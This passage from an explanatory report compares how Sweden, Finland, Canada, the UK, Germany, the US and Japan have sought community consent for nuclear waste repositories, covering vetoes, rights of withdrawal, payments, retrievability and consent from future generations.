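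The act doesn't reopen Östhammar's decision, because it excludes facilities that already have a permit. But the court that granted the Forsmark permit said the permit does not cover waste from any future nuclear programme, according to GPS Daily's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site*. Sweden now wants new reactors, and its government has proposed sharing the fixed costs of a new waste system, which it estimates at 122 billion kronor, according to POWER's *Blykalla, Studsvik File for Up to 1.7 GW of New Swedish Nuclear*. Another municipality could therefore be asked to host the new waste under the new rules.

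The new act also allows a municipality's veto to be overridden. Three Centre Party members, Ådahl, Nordin and Deremar, tried to remove the override in *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:171 En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar*, arguing that a municipality must take on such a long responsibility voluntarily. Four parties dissented in the committee report, according to Riksdagen (2026), but the bill passed. KASAM had already described an override in 2004. Under an earlier version of the law, only a special act of Parliament could cancel a veto, according to the anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen.

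Parliament can also abolish a veto. In June 2026 Swedish municipalities lost their right to refuse uranium mining in a vote decided by the smallest possible margin (Holmberg 2026, *Kommunernas uranveto skrotas*). A legal veto is easier to enforce than a developer's promise, but it lasts only while a majority in Parliament wants to keep it. Nevada's veto was weaker still, because Congress could override it without changing the law that created it.

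Finland is also changing its Nuclear Energy Act. Under the draft described in Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law*, the cabinet would make the Decision-in-Principle and Parliament would receive a report instead of voting. According to a speech introducing the reform, in the records of the Parliament of Finland, the decision would also become more general, with technical control left to later stages. A municipality with a veto over the Decision-in-Principle would then know even less about the facility than Eurajoki did. It would also lose the reassurance of a parliamentary vote, and Lakaniemi says his municipality considered long-term political commitment essential.

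### Why an exit might persuade a community to enter

A right of withdrawal makes it cheaper to find out whether a repository would be acceptable. Suppose a town thinks there is an even chance that the project would be good for it, worth 10 points, or bad for it, costing 20 points. If joining the search commits the town to hosting, its expected result is:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5.

The town should stay out. If it can study the project first and leave when the news is bad, the expected result becomes:

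0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The town should now join, as long as the burden of taking part is less than 5 points. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the right to withdraw is valuable only if it lasts until the town learns which case it is in. A veto that expires before the main safety review offers much less protection.

Communities' behavior is broadly consistent with this. Swedish residents fought the uninvited drilling of the 1980s, but eight municipalities accepted feasibility studies once they could withdraw, and 22 Canadian communities later asked to learn about hosting a repository. When KASAM interviewed leaders in the Swedish candidate municipalities in 2003, they stressed their veto and warned that support for drilling did not guarantee support for a repository.

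But the right to withdraw was not enough by itself to persuade communities to take part, since most Swedish municipalities ignored SKB's 1992 letter and Varberg refused even a study. Money and better consultation also arrived at about the same time as this right, so these cases can't show how much difference it made.

### Why an exit can be hard to use

Withdrawing from a siting process is legally simple, but a town has more to lose each year it stays. After ten years, it has staff whose salaries depend on the process, businesses waiting for contracts and politicians who have staked their reputations on the outcome.

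Ignace's contract shows how payments can favour agreeing. Agreeing was worth C$3 million more than refusing even if the NWMO chose the other site, and far more if it chose Ignace. The NWMO and the township also agreed on an extra C$500,000 if the township finished its decision process by the end of June 2024. Ignace missed that deadline by answering in July, which is a mildly encouraging sign that the bonus did not rush its decision.

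The extra C$3 million for a community that said yes but was not chosen is hard to defend, as is the similar bonus in South Bruce's agreement. Paying the same for a refusal would have cost the NWMO very little and removed an obvious reason to doubt the result.

The leaders of Östhammar and Oskarshamn saw this danger early. In December 2003 they declared that they would not discuss compensation until the authorities had evaluated the industry's proposal, because the subject would distract them from safety. The municipalities abandoned this rule in 2009, when they agreed their joint investment programme with SKB two years before it applied for a licence.

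The withdrawals in Sweden give some support to the worry that jobs and payments make it hard for a community to leave. All four municipalities that refused to continue did so before SKB began its site investigations. The two that let SKB investigate, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, both later supported its plans. Jobs and payments may have kept them in the process, but the most reluctant municipalities may also simply have left first.

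Late refusals do happen. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted no in 2020, and Lincolnshire County Council left the British process after its area had received years of project funding. But neither would have been the municipality collecting the main hosting payments for a repository already under contract, so refusing was easier for them than it would have been for Ignace.

### Consent from people who don't exist yet

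In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues against permanent disposal, partly because later generations can neither agree to a repository nor withdraw from it. A worker who accepts a dangerous job can ask about the risk, demand higher pay and resign. Someone who drinks contaminated water in the year 30,000 can do none of these things, and may not know that the repository exists. Shrader-Frechette would keep the waste in monitored storage for about a century, so that people can still retrieve it while scientists learn more.

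Defenders of disposal reply that waiting also imposes a risk without consent. Spent fuel at the surface needs guards, repairs and new containers, and later generations would have to provide them without having used the electricity. War or poverty could stop the work. Suppose that a society has a 99.9 per cent chance of looking after the waste properly through any given century. The chance that it does so for 1,000 centuries in a row is:

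0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

This argument is strong against storing the waste at the surface forever, but much weaker against Shrader-Frechette's proposal, because the same assumption gives only a 0.1 per cent chance of failure over a single century. The main disagreement is about what happens when that century ends. If every generation has the same reasons to wait, a temporary store becomes permanent without anyone having chosen it.

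Consent can't settle whether a community may bind later generations, because those generations haven't agreed to either option. The present generation still has a duty to leave them no worse off than necessary. In the late 1980s, Sweden's advisory council proposed that a repository should be safe without monitoring or repair but should not make either impossible. Later generations could then leave the repository alone but would have some freedom to change it.

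### How long can the choice stay open?

Retrievability means that people could take the waste out again. It becomes harder in stages:

1. While a disposal tunnel is open, workers can remove the clay around a canister and lift it out.
2. After they fill the tunnel, they have to dig it out again, but they can still use the main shafts.
3. After they seal the shafts, a later society has to sink a new mine, and it has to know where to dig.

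Staged closure keeps the repository in the second stage for longer. Operators can fill each tunnel as they finish it and leave the main access open while they watch how the rock and clay behave. If something goes wrong, they don't have to dig down from the surface.

Keeping a repository open creates safety risks. Operators must keep pumping water out of the tunnels, which can draw oxygen-rich water down from above or salty water up from below. Oxygen corrodes copper, and very salty water can reduce how well the clay swells. An open shaft also gives thieves a way to reach plutonium, and a society that collapsed before closing the repository would leave it half finished. Monitoring cables that run through the clay can also leave a path for water.

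Lakaniemi lists retrievability among Eurajoki's wishes, "but without safety risks". Designers can come close to that by making canisters strong enough to lift out and by keeping good records, but not by leaving the tunnels open.

Sweden and Canada have struck this balance differently. SKB plans to seal the Forsmark repository after the last canister, around 2090, according to taz's *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien*. The NWMO, whose national plan includes retrievability and continuous monitoring, expects to monitor its repository for 70 years after it places the last fuel in 2104. Canadians born in 2120 may therefore find it easier to reconsider the decision than Swedes of the same age.

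Even the Canadian period, the 150 years from the signing of Ignace's contract to the end of monitoring, is about 0.04 per cent of the 400,000 years for which the NWMO estimates that the waste stays dangerous. Retrievability mostly gives a choice to the great-grandchildren of today's residents. Later generations depend on the rock, the clay and the canister for safety, and on the state to deal with failures. In Sweden the state alone is responsible for any clean-up at a repository after final closure, under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i miljöbalken* (2026).

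A host community could give a later generation a say by holding a second vote before final closure, when residents would have decades of measurements to judge by. In Sweden, Finland and Ignace, the municipality's last chance to withdraw comes much earlier. A simple refusal just before closure could leave thousands of canisters in open tunnels, so a late vote would make sense only as a choice between sealing the repository and a funded plan to retrieve the waste or keep monitoring it.

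### Speaking as a citizen of 2525

Saijo (2026), in *A future design approach to nuclear waste repository siting*, proposes asking present residents to speak for future ones. His method, called Future Design, typically takes four full days:

1. Participants judge decisions that their ancestors made, and imagine how things would have gone if they had chosen differently.
2. People from the possible host community meet people from the cities that used the electricity, and discuss today's risks and benefits.
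3. Both groups imagine that they live in 2525 or 3000. They may put on robes, write messages to the present and explain how the choices of 2026 shaped their world.
4. They return to the present and write joint recommendations.

Saijo thinks this would help residents see hosting as something to be proud of, whereas compensation makes it look like a transaction. He finds no sign that Finland, Sweden or France systematically used anything similar.

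Saijo's evidence comes from subjects other than repositories. He cites experiments in which people who looked back from an imagined future became more supportive of sustainable public finances, and others in which negotiating with someone who played a future person led groups to leave more resources for later generations. He also cites deliberations in Japanese municipalities, and he co-wrote at least three of all these studies. Saijo acknowledges the lack of evidence on repositories and calls for trials comparing his method with ordinary deliberation in two or three municipalities that have nuclear facilities.

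Saijo insists that participants must know the purpose of the exercise and be free to reject a repository, but he also proposes to measure the exercise's success partly by how much pride it produces. That is some reason for caution, because a resident who imagines grateful descendants will probably feel better about saying yes. The resident could just as easily imagine descendants who face a leaking canister and don't know who to blame, so a fair trial would have to give both futures equal time.

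The exercise may still help people reason about consequences they would otherwise ignore, but it cannot obtain consent from future generations, because all the participants are alive now. Even the year 3000 is less than 1 per cent of the way through the 100,000 years that Saijo wants participants to consider.

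## Why did voluntary siting collapse in the UK, Germany and the United States?

In the UK and the United States, higher levels of government overruled most of the communities that wanted to continue. Germany never asked for volunteers. The British search has since restarted and still has candidates in west Cumbria, and the US government began a new search in 2026 by inviting states to take the waste.

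### West Cumbria, 2013

In 2008 the UK government asked communities whether they would discuss hosting a repository. Copeland and Allerdale, two neighbouring boroughs in west Cumbria, responded, and Cumbria County Council joined them. Copeland contains Sellafield, the nuclear complex that stores much of the country's most radioactive waste.

The first three stages took about four years, according to World Nuclear News' *Cumbrian councils to explore radwaste options*. The fourth would have included basic studies of whether the geology was suitable. Seventeen organisations, including churches, trade unions, farmers and the Lake District park authority, discussed the project in a local partnership, but Copeland Borough Council (2013) lists only the three councils as decision-making bodies. Ministers had agreed in November 2011 that the search would continue only if both the borough and the county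 voted yes (UK government, 2013).

On 30 January 2013, Copeland's cabinet voted 6 to 1 to continue the search and the county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 to stop, according to World Nuclear News' *UK waste policy runs aground*. Allerdale's executive also backed the search, by 5 to 2 according to a local political blog (chris4copeland (2013), in *Copeland votes 6 to 1 for stage 4*), but by then its vote could not change the outcome. If those figures are right, 14 of the 24 votes across the three cabinets were for continuing.

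Blake (2013) reports in *Cumbria nuclear store decision upheld on appeal* that the county mainly cited doubts about the geology and fear of damage to the Lake District's image. Its cabinet was also unhappy that the right of withdrawal was not yet in law. A county scrutiny panel unanimously upheld the decision three weeks later.

Supporters of the search could fairly complain that the county had cited doubtful geology as a reason to cancel the geological studies, but the doubts were long-standing. In 1997, after a long public inquiry, the government had refused permission for an underground rock laboratory near Sellafield. Critics of the site had used earlier drilling results to argue that the rock was too complicated. A councillor who believed those critics had some reason to cancel the studies and spare residents several more years of worry.

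According to World Nuclear News' *Cumbrians back repository site search*, Ipsos MORI asked 3,000 residents of Cumbria about taking part in the search for a repository site, with no commitment to host one. Blake overstates the result by reporting that 53 per cent of Cumbrians favoured building a repository in one of the two boroughs. The county stopped the search even though most residents were apparently willing to continue it.

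The most likely explanation is that the county represented different interests. Copeland's economy depended on the nuclear industry, and it already had the waste. Much of the rest of Cumbria relies on tourism and would have shared any damage to the area's reputation without getting many of the jobs.

### Lincolnshire, 2025

When the government relaunched the search in 2018, it removed the rule that had ended the first one. A local partnership now needs only one of the area's principal councils to belong, so a borough can continue if its county leaves, or vice versa. By the end of 2022 there were four partnerships, according to the Environment Agency's *Supporting the siting process for a geological disposal facility (GDF)* (2022). Three were in Cumbria. Nuclear Waste Services dropped one of these, Allerdale, in 2023 because it had too little suitable rock.

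The fourth was at Theddlethorpe, on the Lincolnshire coast. The county council joined the early talks in 2021 but said it did not support a repository, according to Lincolnshire County Council's *‘We’re out!’* (2025). The original proposal was for surface buildings on a disused gas terminal and a repository under the seabed. In early 2025 Nuclear Waste Services turned to open countryside between two inland villages because of competing interests in the terminal site (LincsOnline's *Champagne corks pop as campaigners toast victory*).

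East Lindsey District Council's executive then voted unanimously to leave, as BBC's *Council withdraws from nuclear waste talks* reported. This would have ended the search under the old rule, but the new one allowed it to continue because the county was still a member. Reform UK then took control of the county council in the May elections. The council's new leader, Sean Matthews, had promised to withdraw on his first day. The county left on 3 June, and Nuclear Waste Services began to close the partnership.

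The move inland explains the collapse better than the election does. Residents had spent more than three years discussing an old industrial site and then learned that the buildings might go on farmland. The election settled the timing, but East Lindsey, which was not run by Reform UK, had already withdrawn. An implementer may have good reasons to change its plans, but it can't expect goodwill towards the first plan to carry over to the second.

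To opponents in Lincolnshire, the process had worked as the government promised. The UK lost a candidate site and several years, but it didn't have to go to court against a county that opposed the repository.

The remaining candidates are the two Copeland partnerships. According to Cooper, the government could have a repository ready for waste in the 2050s, at a cost of £20 billion to £53 billion in 2017–18 prices. The old conflict between borough and county can't recur there, because the government replaced both councils with a single one, Cumberland, in 2023. Opposition can still grow, however. *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026) reports that environmental groups left the South Copeland partnership in July 2026. Their departure doesn't stop the search, but it leaves fewer critics in the partnership.

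### Germany never asked

In 1977 the state government of Lower Saxony chose Gorleben, a salt dome near the East German border, as the site for a national waste centre. It had not consulted residents, and protests continued for decades. In 1999 the federal environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, appointed an expert committee, AkEnd, to design a new search covering the whole country.

AkEnd reported in December 2002. Its proposal combined geology with voluntary participation:

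1. Geologists would exclude unsuitable areas and identify the most favourable of those left.
2. Residents of the selected regions would vote on whether to allow exploration from the surface.
3. They would vote again before anyone explored underground, which AkEnd wanted to happen at two sites or more.
4. Residents would give their opinion on the final choice, and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, would make it.

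If too few regions agreed to take part, the Bundestag would decide how to continue. A refusal would therefore have carried considerable weight but would not have been an absolute veto.

AkEnd wanted the political parties, the states, the power companies and the campaigners to agree on the rules before the search began. These talks never got going. The companies had already spent more than a billion euros at Gorleben and saw no need for another search, and neither did the Christian Democrats, then in opposition. After the 2005 election, the Christian Democrats formed a coalition with Trittin's former partners, the Social Democrats, but the two parties couldn't agree on what to do. In 2010 the next government resumed exploration at Gorleben.

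AkEnd's plan failed because Germany already had a site that some of the parties whose participation it needed wanted to keep. No German community refused under the plan, so it can't be counted as a failed test of volunteering.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 led Germany to close its reactors permanently, which made a compromise easier. Parliament passed a site selection law in 2013 and revised it substantially in 2017. The search starts with the whole country and aims to find the site with the best possible safety for a million years. The implementer, the federal company BGE, proposes areas, and the Bundestag then decides by law which regions to explore from the surface, which sites to explore underground and which one to use. Regional conferences can demand that BGE re-examine its proposals, and affected residents and municipalities can go to court, but no municipality or state has a veto.

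Supporters of denying German states a veto can point to Bavaria, whose governing parties declared in 2018, before BGE had published any results, that their state was not a suitable location. If each state had held a veto, the search could easily have lost large areas of good rock before anyone had studied them.

In 2020 BGE published a first list of 90 areas covering 54 per cent of the country, which left out Gorleben. Removing the local veto has not made the search quick. The law set a target of 2031 for choosing a site, but BGE said in 2022 that the choice would come between 2046 and 2068, and a 2024 study for the federal regulator put it at 2074. Exploration and review take up most of this time, so a country that doesn't ask for consent can still take longer than Sweden or Finland did.

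### The Nuclear Waste Negotiator

The United States sought volunteer hosts while imposing the Yucca Mountain site on Nevada. The 1987 law that singled out the site also created the Office of the Nuclear Waste Negotiator to find a state or tribe willing to host a repository or a temporary store for spent fuel. In practice, the office looked for a temporary store. Congress would have had to approve any agreement.

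David Leroy, a former lieutenant governor of Idaho, became the first negotiator in 1990 and offered grants in stages. An applicant could receive $100,000 to learn about the project, then $200,000 to study it further, and finally up to $2.8 million to negotiate and examine possible sites. Applicants could take the early grants without committing to host.

Four counties and more than a dozen tribes applied. The counties soon ran into trouble:

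- **Grant County, North Dakota.** Voters recalled the commissioners who had applied.
- **Fremont County, Wyoming.** Governor Mike Sullivan stopped the county in 1992, partly because he doubted that the federal government would keep its promises.
- **San Juan County, Utah.** Governor Mike Leavitt stopped the county soon after he took office in 1993.
- **Apache County, Arizona.** The county got no further than the first stage.

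Tribes did not need a governor's permission, so they were soon the only serious candidates. Critics accused the government of targeting poor Indigenous communities with waste that everyone else had refused. Wendell Chino, the president of the Mescalero Apache in New Mexico, replied that his people could judge a business proposal for themselves. New Mexico's politicians opposed the project, and in 1993 Congress ended funding for the largest grants.

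The Mescalero leadership then negotiated directly with a group of power companies. On 31 January 1995 members rejected the store by 490 votes to 362. Supporters petitioned for a second vote, and on 9 March members approved it by 593 to 372. Opponents alleged that the tribal leadership, which controlled many local jobs and homes, had pressed people to change their minds. A community must be able to reconsider, but a second vote five weeks after the first, with no new evidence on safety, is poor proof of consent. The project ended when talks with the companies collapsed in 1996.

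The negotiator's office closed in January 1995 without an agreement. The most direct explanation is opposition from governors, who understandably feared that a temporary store might become permanent because Yucca Mountain was in dispute. *Can Collaboration Succeed in Siting a Spent Nuclear Fuel Facility* (2025), a review of American siting, predicts that communities will assume the same about new stores, since estimates of how long "interim" lasts range from 40 to 300 years.

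According to the review, the Department of Energy asked for comments on a consent-based process in December 2015, published a first version in 2017 and later revised it for temporary storage. In early 2025 the department renamed the programme "collaboration-based siting".

### States volunteer in 2026

In January 2026 the department invited states to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. Each would combine fuel factories, reprocessing and waste disposal, and might add reactors and data centres. The benefits offered are much larger than the negotiator's grants. According to AP's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026), the department says the campuses could attract up to $50 billion in private investment and raise as much as $10 billion in state and local taxes.

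The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Establishment of Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) was addressed to states and offered preference to those that proposed faster timetables. It envisages the first facilities in about 2027, although a repository would take longer. The department asks for sites with strong state and local government support, but leaves who will consult communities and tribes to be settled in its eventual contract with the state. It describes the purpose of this outreach as "to build support for Innovation Campus activities". A suggested clause headed "Termination and Dispute Resolution" describes only how to resolve disputes. These terms are suggestions, so a state could still negotiate a right of withdrawal for itself or for the chosen community.

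Twenty-six states showed some interest. In July, Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho signed non-binding agreements to explore the idea, and West Virginia joined them in September.

West Virginia's offer to store nuclear waste lasted about three weeks, according to a Washington Post report by Evan Halper, reposted by nuclear-news as *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (2026). Governor Patrick Morrisey's energy office had offered four sites without consulting residents or local officials, although its proposal called community support "foundational". The Charleston Gazette-Mail obtained the proposal through a public records request. One site was a flooded limestone quarry near Harpers Ferry that was popular for bungee jumping, and half the property was a protected battlefield. The president of the county commission told Halper he had thought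 the proposal was a joke.

Morrisey first called the newspaper's report "fake news". On 30 September his administration sent a letter declining to proceed, and he said the state would not be a dumping ground for waste, according to *W.Va. backs out of consideration for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus* (News and Sentinel, 2026).

The quarry was probably a bad site regardless of how the state handled it, but secrecy made the reaction worse because residents learned about the waste and the governor's silence on the same day. In West Virginia, the state made its decision before the communities found out, although a department spokesman told Halper that the programme was a huge success because states and communities could decide for themselves.

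On 1 December the department announced that it would start drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. Idaho is still negotiating, but its governor has promised to protect a large aquifer from waste disposal, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). Congress would also have to approve a new disposal site. In Oklahoma, which has never had a nuclear power plant, six cities have shown significant interest, while Indigenous campaigners warn of a threat to tribal sovereignty, according to KGOU's *Hurdles remain in Oklahoma’s path to nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026).

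The Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, another tribe that had taken the negotiator's grants, planned to store spent fuel on its reservation in Tooele County, and Utah spent years fighting the plan. Utah now wants its campus in the same county, and legislators are drafting bills to exempt the site from the state's restrictions on high-level waste, according to KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026). State opposition can evidently change, at least when the state expects to share in the benefits.

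Starting with governors avoids the obstacle that stopped the counties in the 1990s, but a governor can now volunteer a county that has not agreed. *A better way to store nuclear waste* (Tuler and Webler, 2021) asks how separate decisions by counties, tribes and states could be combined into a single decision to consent, a question the 2026 invitation leaves open. The paper describes a company in Texas that claimed local consent based on a narrow vote on a bond issue, even though voters had not been asked about nuclear waste.

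### Which causes were missing where siting worked?

Most of the supposed causes of failure were also present in at least one country that found a host.

| Cause | Where it did damage | Sweden and Finland | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between levels of government | West Cumbria, US counties, West Virginia | Mostly absent | Present among host and neighbouring governments |
| Secrecy | West Virginia | Present in Eurajoki's payment talks | Present in Wabigoon Lake's private terms |
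| Doubts about geology | West Cumbria, Gorleben | Present in Sweden, though mostly about the copper | Present, with the full review still to come |
| No early benefit | Possibly West Cumbria | Present in Sweden | Absent |
| Short political terms | Lincolnshire, Germany, US | Elections, but stable national plans | Elections, but a stable plan until 2026 |

The clearest difference from Sweden and Finland is conflict between levels of government. In those two countries, the municipality that would receive the jobs and tax revenue could also refuse the repository, and no regional government had a second veto. This was partly because the right to refuse was limited to a small area. Tierp refused its own site investigation but couldn't stop its neighbour Östhammar from agreeing to one. A county council like Cumbria's would object, with some justification, that this is unfair to neighbouring residents.

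Canada's siting process continued despite the disagreement between South Bruce and the Saugeen Ojibway Nation because the NWMO had a second site with willing hosts. West Cumbria also had two candidate boroughs, but one county could reject both in a single vote.

Secrecy seems to do more harm when it hides which site is being considered than when it hides payment talks. Eurajoki's residents didn't see the minutes of those talks, but they had known for years that Olkiluoto was a candidate, while people near the West Virginia quarry had no such warning.

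Technical doubts also arose where siting succeeded, as the Swedish copper dispute shows. But by the time Östhammar voted, critics and the regulator had detailed results to examine, whereas Cumbria's county councillors had only old and disputed data for an area that nobody had yet studied properly under the new process.

The lack of early money may have mattered in Cumbria, where the government had promised the eventual host a benefits package without saying how large it would be. But it was not decisive in general, since Lincolnshire left the siting process despite being eligible for yearly project money, and Östhammar agreed to the site investigation without any promise of compensation.

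Short political terms are harder to dismiss as a cause. Finland's search survived elections because the main parties supported the same plan. Germany's parties disagreed about Gorleben, and by the end Lincolnshire's search depended on the majority in one council. A siting law can't guarantee cross-party agreement, but a government can seek it before asking for volunteers.

Copeland is the closest British equivalent of Eurajoki or Östhammar, with a large nuclear employer, waste already in the area and a council that wanted to continue. Under Swedish rules, the county could not have stopped Copeland from continuing in 2013. The studies would have gone ahead, though Copeland might still have been rejected because its rock was unsuitable.

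## What do Japan's literature surveys show about volunteering in stages?

A Japanese municipality can agree to a literature survey, the first stage of choosing a repository site, without committing to the second. The survey is a two-year study of existing documents and brings up to ¥2 billion in government grants. Five places have agreed to one since 2020. None has gone on to drilling, and the prefectural governor opposes drilling in the two places where the survey is finished.

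### Three surveys before a site

Unlike Sweden, Finland and Canada, Japan plans to bury its waste as glass. It reprocesses spent fuel and melts the leftover liquid into glass, which sets in steel containers 1.3 metres tall. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization of Japan (NUMO), set up under a 2000 law, is responsible for disposal. NUMO's slides *高レベル放射性廃棄物の地層処分について* (2026) put the stock at about 2,500 containers, or 28,000 if the spent fuel already in the country is counted as glass. NUMO wants a single repository for at least 40,000 containers, more than 300 metres down.

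NUMO has to complete three surveys before the final choice of a site:

| Stage | Work | Length | Grant ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature survey | Desk study of maps, papers and data | About 2 years | ¥2 billion (¥1 billion a year) |
| Preliminary investigation | Boreholes and other fieldwork | About 4 years | ¥7 billion (¥2 billion a year) |
| Detailed investigation | Tests in an underground facility | About 14 years | Not yet set |

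A municipality enters the process by applying or by accepting a request from the government. After each survey, the industry minister must hear from the mayor and the prefecture's governor before the process can continue. The governor has no such role before the literature survey.

The law is weaker than many residents probably assume. It obliges the minister to "fully respect" the opinions of the mayor and governor but doesn't contain the word "consent", according to *常陸大宮市の「核のごみ」文献調査、市民説明会の資料公表 茨城県知事は次の段階に不同意* (2026), in which the little-known news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun compares the law with the official documents. The power to refuse comes from a government promise, made in writing to the city of Hitachiomiya in August 2026, never to select an area against the opinion of its mayor or governor.

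### Toyo withdraws

Toyo, a small coastal town on the island of Shikoku, was the first applicant. Its mayor applied in January 2007 although most of the town assembly was against it. He resigned that April to seek re-election and lost heavily to an opponent of the survey, who withdrew the application. *日本启动调查在东京附近设立核废料填埋场* (Jing, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, also attributes the withdrawal to residents' opposition.

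The survey never started, so Toyo went through a bitter election without learning anything about its geology. NUMO did not begin a literature survey anywhere for another 13 years.

### Suttsu and Kamoenai

Suttsu and Kamoenai are fishing communities in Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost prefecture, with fewer than 4,000 people between them. Suttsu's mayor, Haruo Kataoka, applied for a survey in 2020 after meeting with residents, the assembly and local businesses. In Kamoenai, the chamber of commerce petitioned for a survey and the assembly backed it. The government then requested one, and the mayor, Masayuki Takahashi, accepted. *高レベル放射性廃棄物最終処分施設の立地* (Noda, 2021), a law journal article, reports that the minister approved both surveys on 17 November 2020.

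By NUMO's account, Kataoka wanted to get the whole country thinking about disposal, and Takahashi hoped to win the understanding of every villager. Lee (2025), in *Ainu land rights in crosshairs as Hokkaido communities debate nuclear waste*, gives a plainer reason, which is that both mayors were trying to secure subsidies. These motives are compatible, but the money was certainly large for places of this size. If both municipalities drew the full grant and kept all of it, it would come to at least:

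(2 × ¥2 billion) ÷ 4,000 residents = ¥1 million each.

In Hitachiomiya, which has about 35,000 people, the same grant is worth about ¥57,000 per resident. Because the ceiling is the same for every municipality, the offer is most tempting to the smallest ones, whatever their geology.

Voters re-elected both mayors. In October 2021, Kataoka beat a challenger who wanted to stop the survey, by 1,135 votes to 900. Takahashi won a seventh term in February 2026 while openly supporting boreholes, according to Jiji Press' *Hokkaido Village Mayor Backing Nuclear Site Survey Wins Re-Election*. One of his two challengers opposed the drilling and the other suggested conditional support. Takahashi's win is the better evidence of willingness, because the villagers already had the survey's findings. But he also told them that accepting boreholes did not mean hosting a repository, so they still haven't said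 whether they would host one.

NUMO finished both survey reports in 2024. It ruled out no part of Suttsu, but in Kamoenai it excluded everything within 15 kilometres of the volcano Mount Shakotan, which left only the southern end of the village. It proposed drilling boreholes in the remaining areas and listed things to check. Around Suttsu these included how far a fault extends underground, possible centres of past volcanic activity, and low-frequency earthquakes that might mean a new volcano could form. A literature survey can only rule out unsuitable areas, so these reports establish that drilling would be worthwhile, not that either site is suitable.

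The drilling has not begun because Hokkaido's governor, Naomichi Suzuki, opposes it. The Japan News' *Nuclear Waste Disposal Site* (2026), an editorial from the Yomiuri newspaper, notes that he has agreed to restart the prefecture's Tomari nuclear plant, and argues that a country that keeps using reactors must build a repository. Japan does need one, but that doesn't show it belongs in Hokkaido. Suzuki's opposition was also predictable, since a Hokkaido ordinance from 2000 had already declared such waste hard to accept.

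Lee reports that Indigenous land rights have deepened the division in both communities. The Ainu lived in Hokkaido before Japan annexed it in 1869. The siting law requires the minister to hear from a mayor and a governor, so the Ainu, unlike Wabigoon Lake in Canada, have no decision of their own.

### Genkai, a town with reactors

Genkai, on the southwestern island of Kyushu, was the first municipality with a nuclear plant to accept a survey. Its procedure resembled Kamoenai's. Local construction, restaurant and hotel associations petitioned the assembly, which agreed in April 2024, and Mayor Shintaro Wakiyama accepted the survey in May. It started on 10 June, according to Jiji Press' *Nuclear Waste Survey Starts in 3rd Municipality in Japan*.

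The argument for accepting differed from Hokkaido's. Supporters thought a town with reactors should cooperate with the government on waste, which is roughly what the industry awareness account would predict. Index's *Nukleáris hulladéktárolót építenének egy japán város alá* (2024), which relies on the Kyodo news agency, reports that local groups also hoped for up to ¥2 billion, while Wakiyama denied that subsidies had influenced his decision.

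Genkai's mayor later described accepting the survey as a way to encourage other areas to come forward, according to KBC's *玄海町長「新町長のもとで判断を」 ”核のごみ”文献調査どうする？* (2026). The geology makes this believable. The government's 2017 map of the country's rock puts most of Genkai in the category for land with mineral resources, where future generations might dig. That would have discouraged a mayor who seriously expected to host the repository, though according to the map, a survey may find areas free of minerals.

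Saga's governor, Yoshinori Yamaguchi, opposes a repository in his prefecture. Wakiyama lost the mayoral election of 26 July 2026 to a newcomer, Daisuke Hidaka, before the survey results were released, and left the next step to Hidaka. KBC doesn't attribute Wakiyama's defeat to the survey, so the result can't be counted as a vote against the survey.

### The government starts asking

Waiting for volunteers had produced three surveys in more than two decades, and other places were dropping out before a survey could begin. In 2023, the assembly on the island of Tsushima backed a petition for a survey, but the mayor refused. Business leaders in Masuda, in Shimane Prefecture, considered a petition in May 2025 but gave up when the governor objected, according to The Japan News' *Seeking Nuclear Waste Site, Japan Eyes Remote Island of Minami-Torishima* (2026).

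In March 2026 the industry ministry asked the village of Ogasawara to accept a literature survey of Minamitorishima, an island that is part of the village. It was the first such request made without a local petition or assembly vote. The island is state-owned, lies 1,950 kilometres from central Tokyo, and has no civilian residents, only about 30 government and military staff. It covers 1.5 square kilometres, and NUMO expects the tunnels to need 6 to 10 square kilometres, so most of them would have to run under the seabed. The survey began in May.

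The ministry approached Hitachiomiya, a city in Ibaraki Prefecture northeast of Tokyo, on 31 August. Some residents had asked for a survey, but the city had not. The mayor, Sadayuki Suzuki, accepted on 30 September, and NUMO began work on 15 October. His reasons included that the city had lost 30 per cent of its population in 30 years and that a national project could give it a future.

On 23 October the ministry briefed Kushima, a city of about 14,000 people in Miyazaki Prefecture, and three neighbouring municipalities. Kushima's mayor said he had received no request and that nothing had been decided, according to Jiji Press' *Southwestern Japan City Briefed on N-Waste Site Survey*. Wang (2026) reported in *日媒：日本政府有意在宫崎县设立核废料填埋场* that the governor was surprised and had "many questions".

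| Place | How it entered | Survey began | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suttsu | Mayor applied | November 2020 | Survey finished, governor opposes drilling |
| Kamoenai | Local petition, then government request | November 2020 | Survey finished, governor opposes drilling |
| Genkai | Local petition, then government request | June 2024 | Results still due in August, governor opposes a repository |
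| Minamitorishima | Government request | May 2026 | Survey under way |
| Hitachiomiya | Government request | October 2026 | Survey under way, governor refuses drilling |

### The governor comes last

Ibaraki's governor, Kazuhiko Oigawa, announced two days after the mayor accepted the survey that he would not agree to drilling. He argued that the prefecture already has a nuclear plant and contributes a great deal to national energy policy, so adding a repository would make its burdens disproportionate to its benefits (TBS NEWS DIG, *茨城県知事「概要調査に同意しない」 常陸大宮市“核のごみ”文献調査受け入れめぐり*, 2026). He acknowledged that Japan needs a repository and that the survey was the mayor's decision. But he said that he would still refuse even if the city's residents voted for the repository, and that the prefecture did not want a share of the grant.

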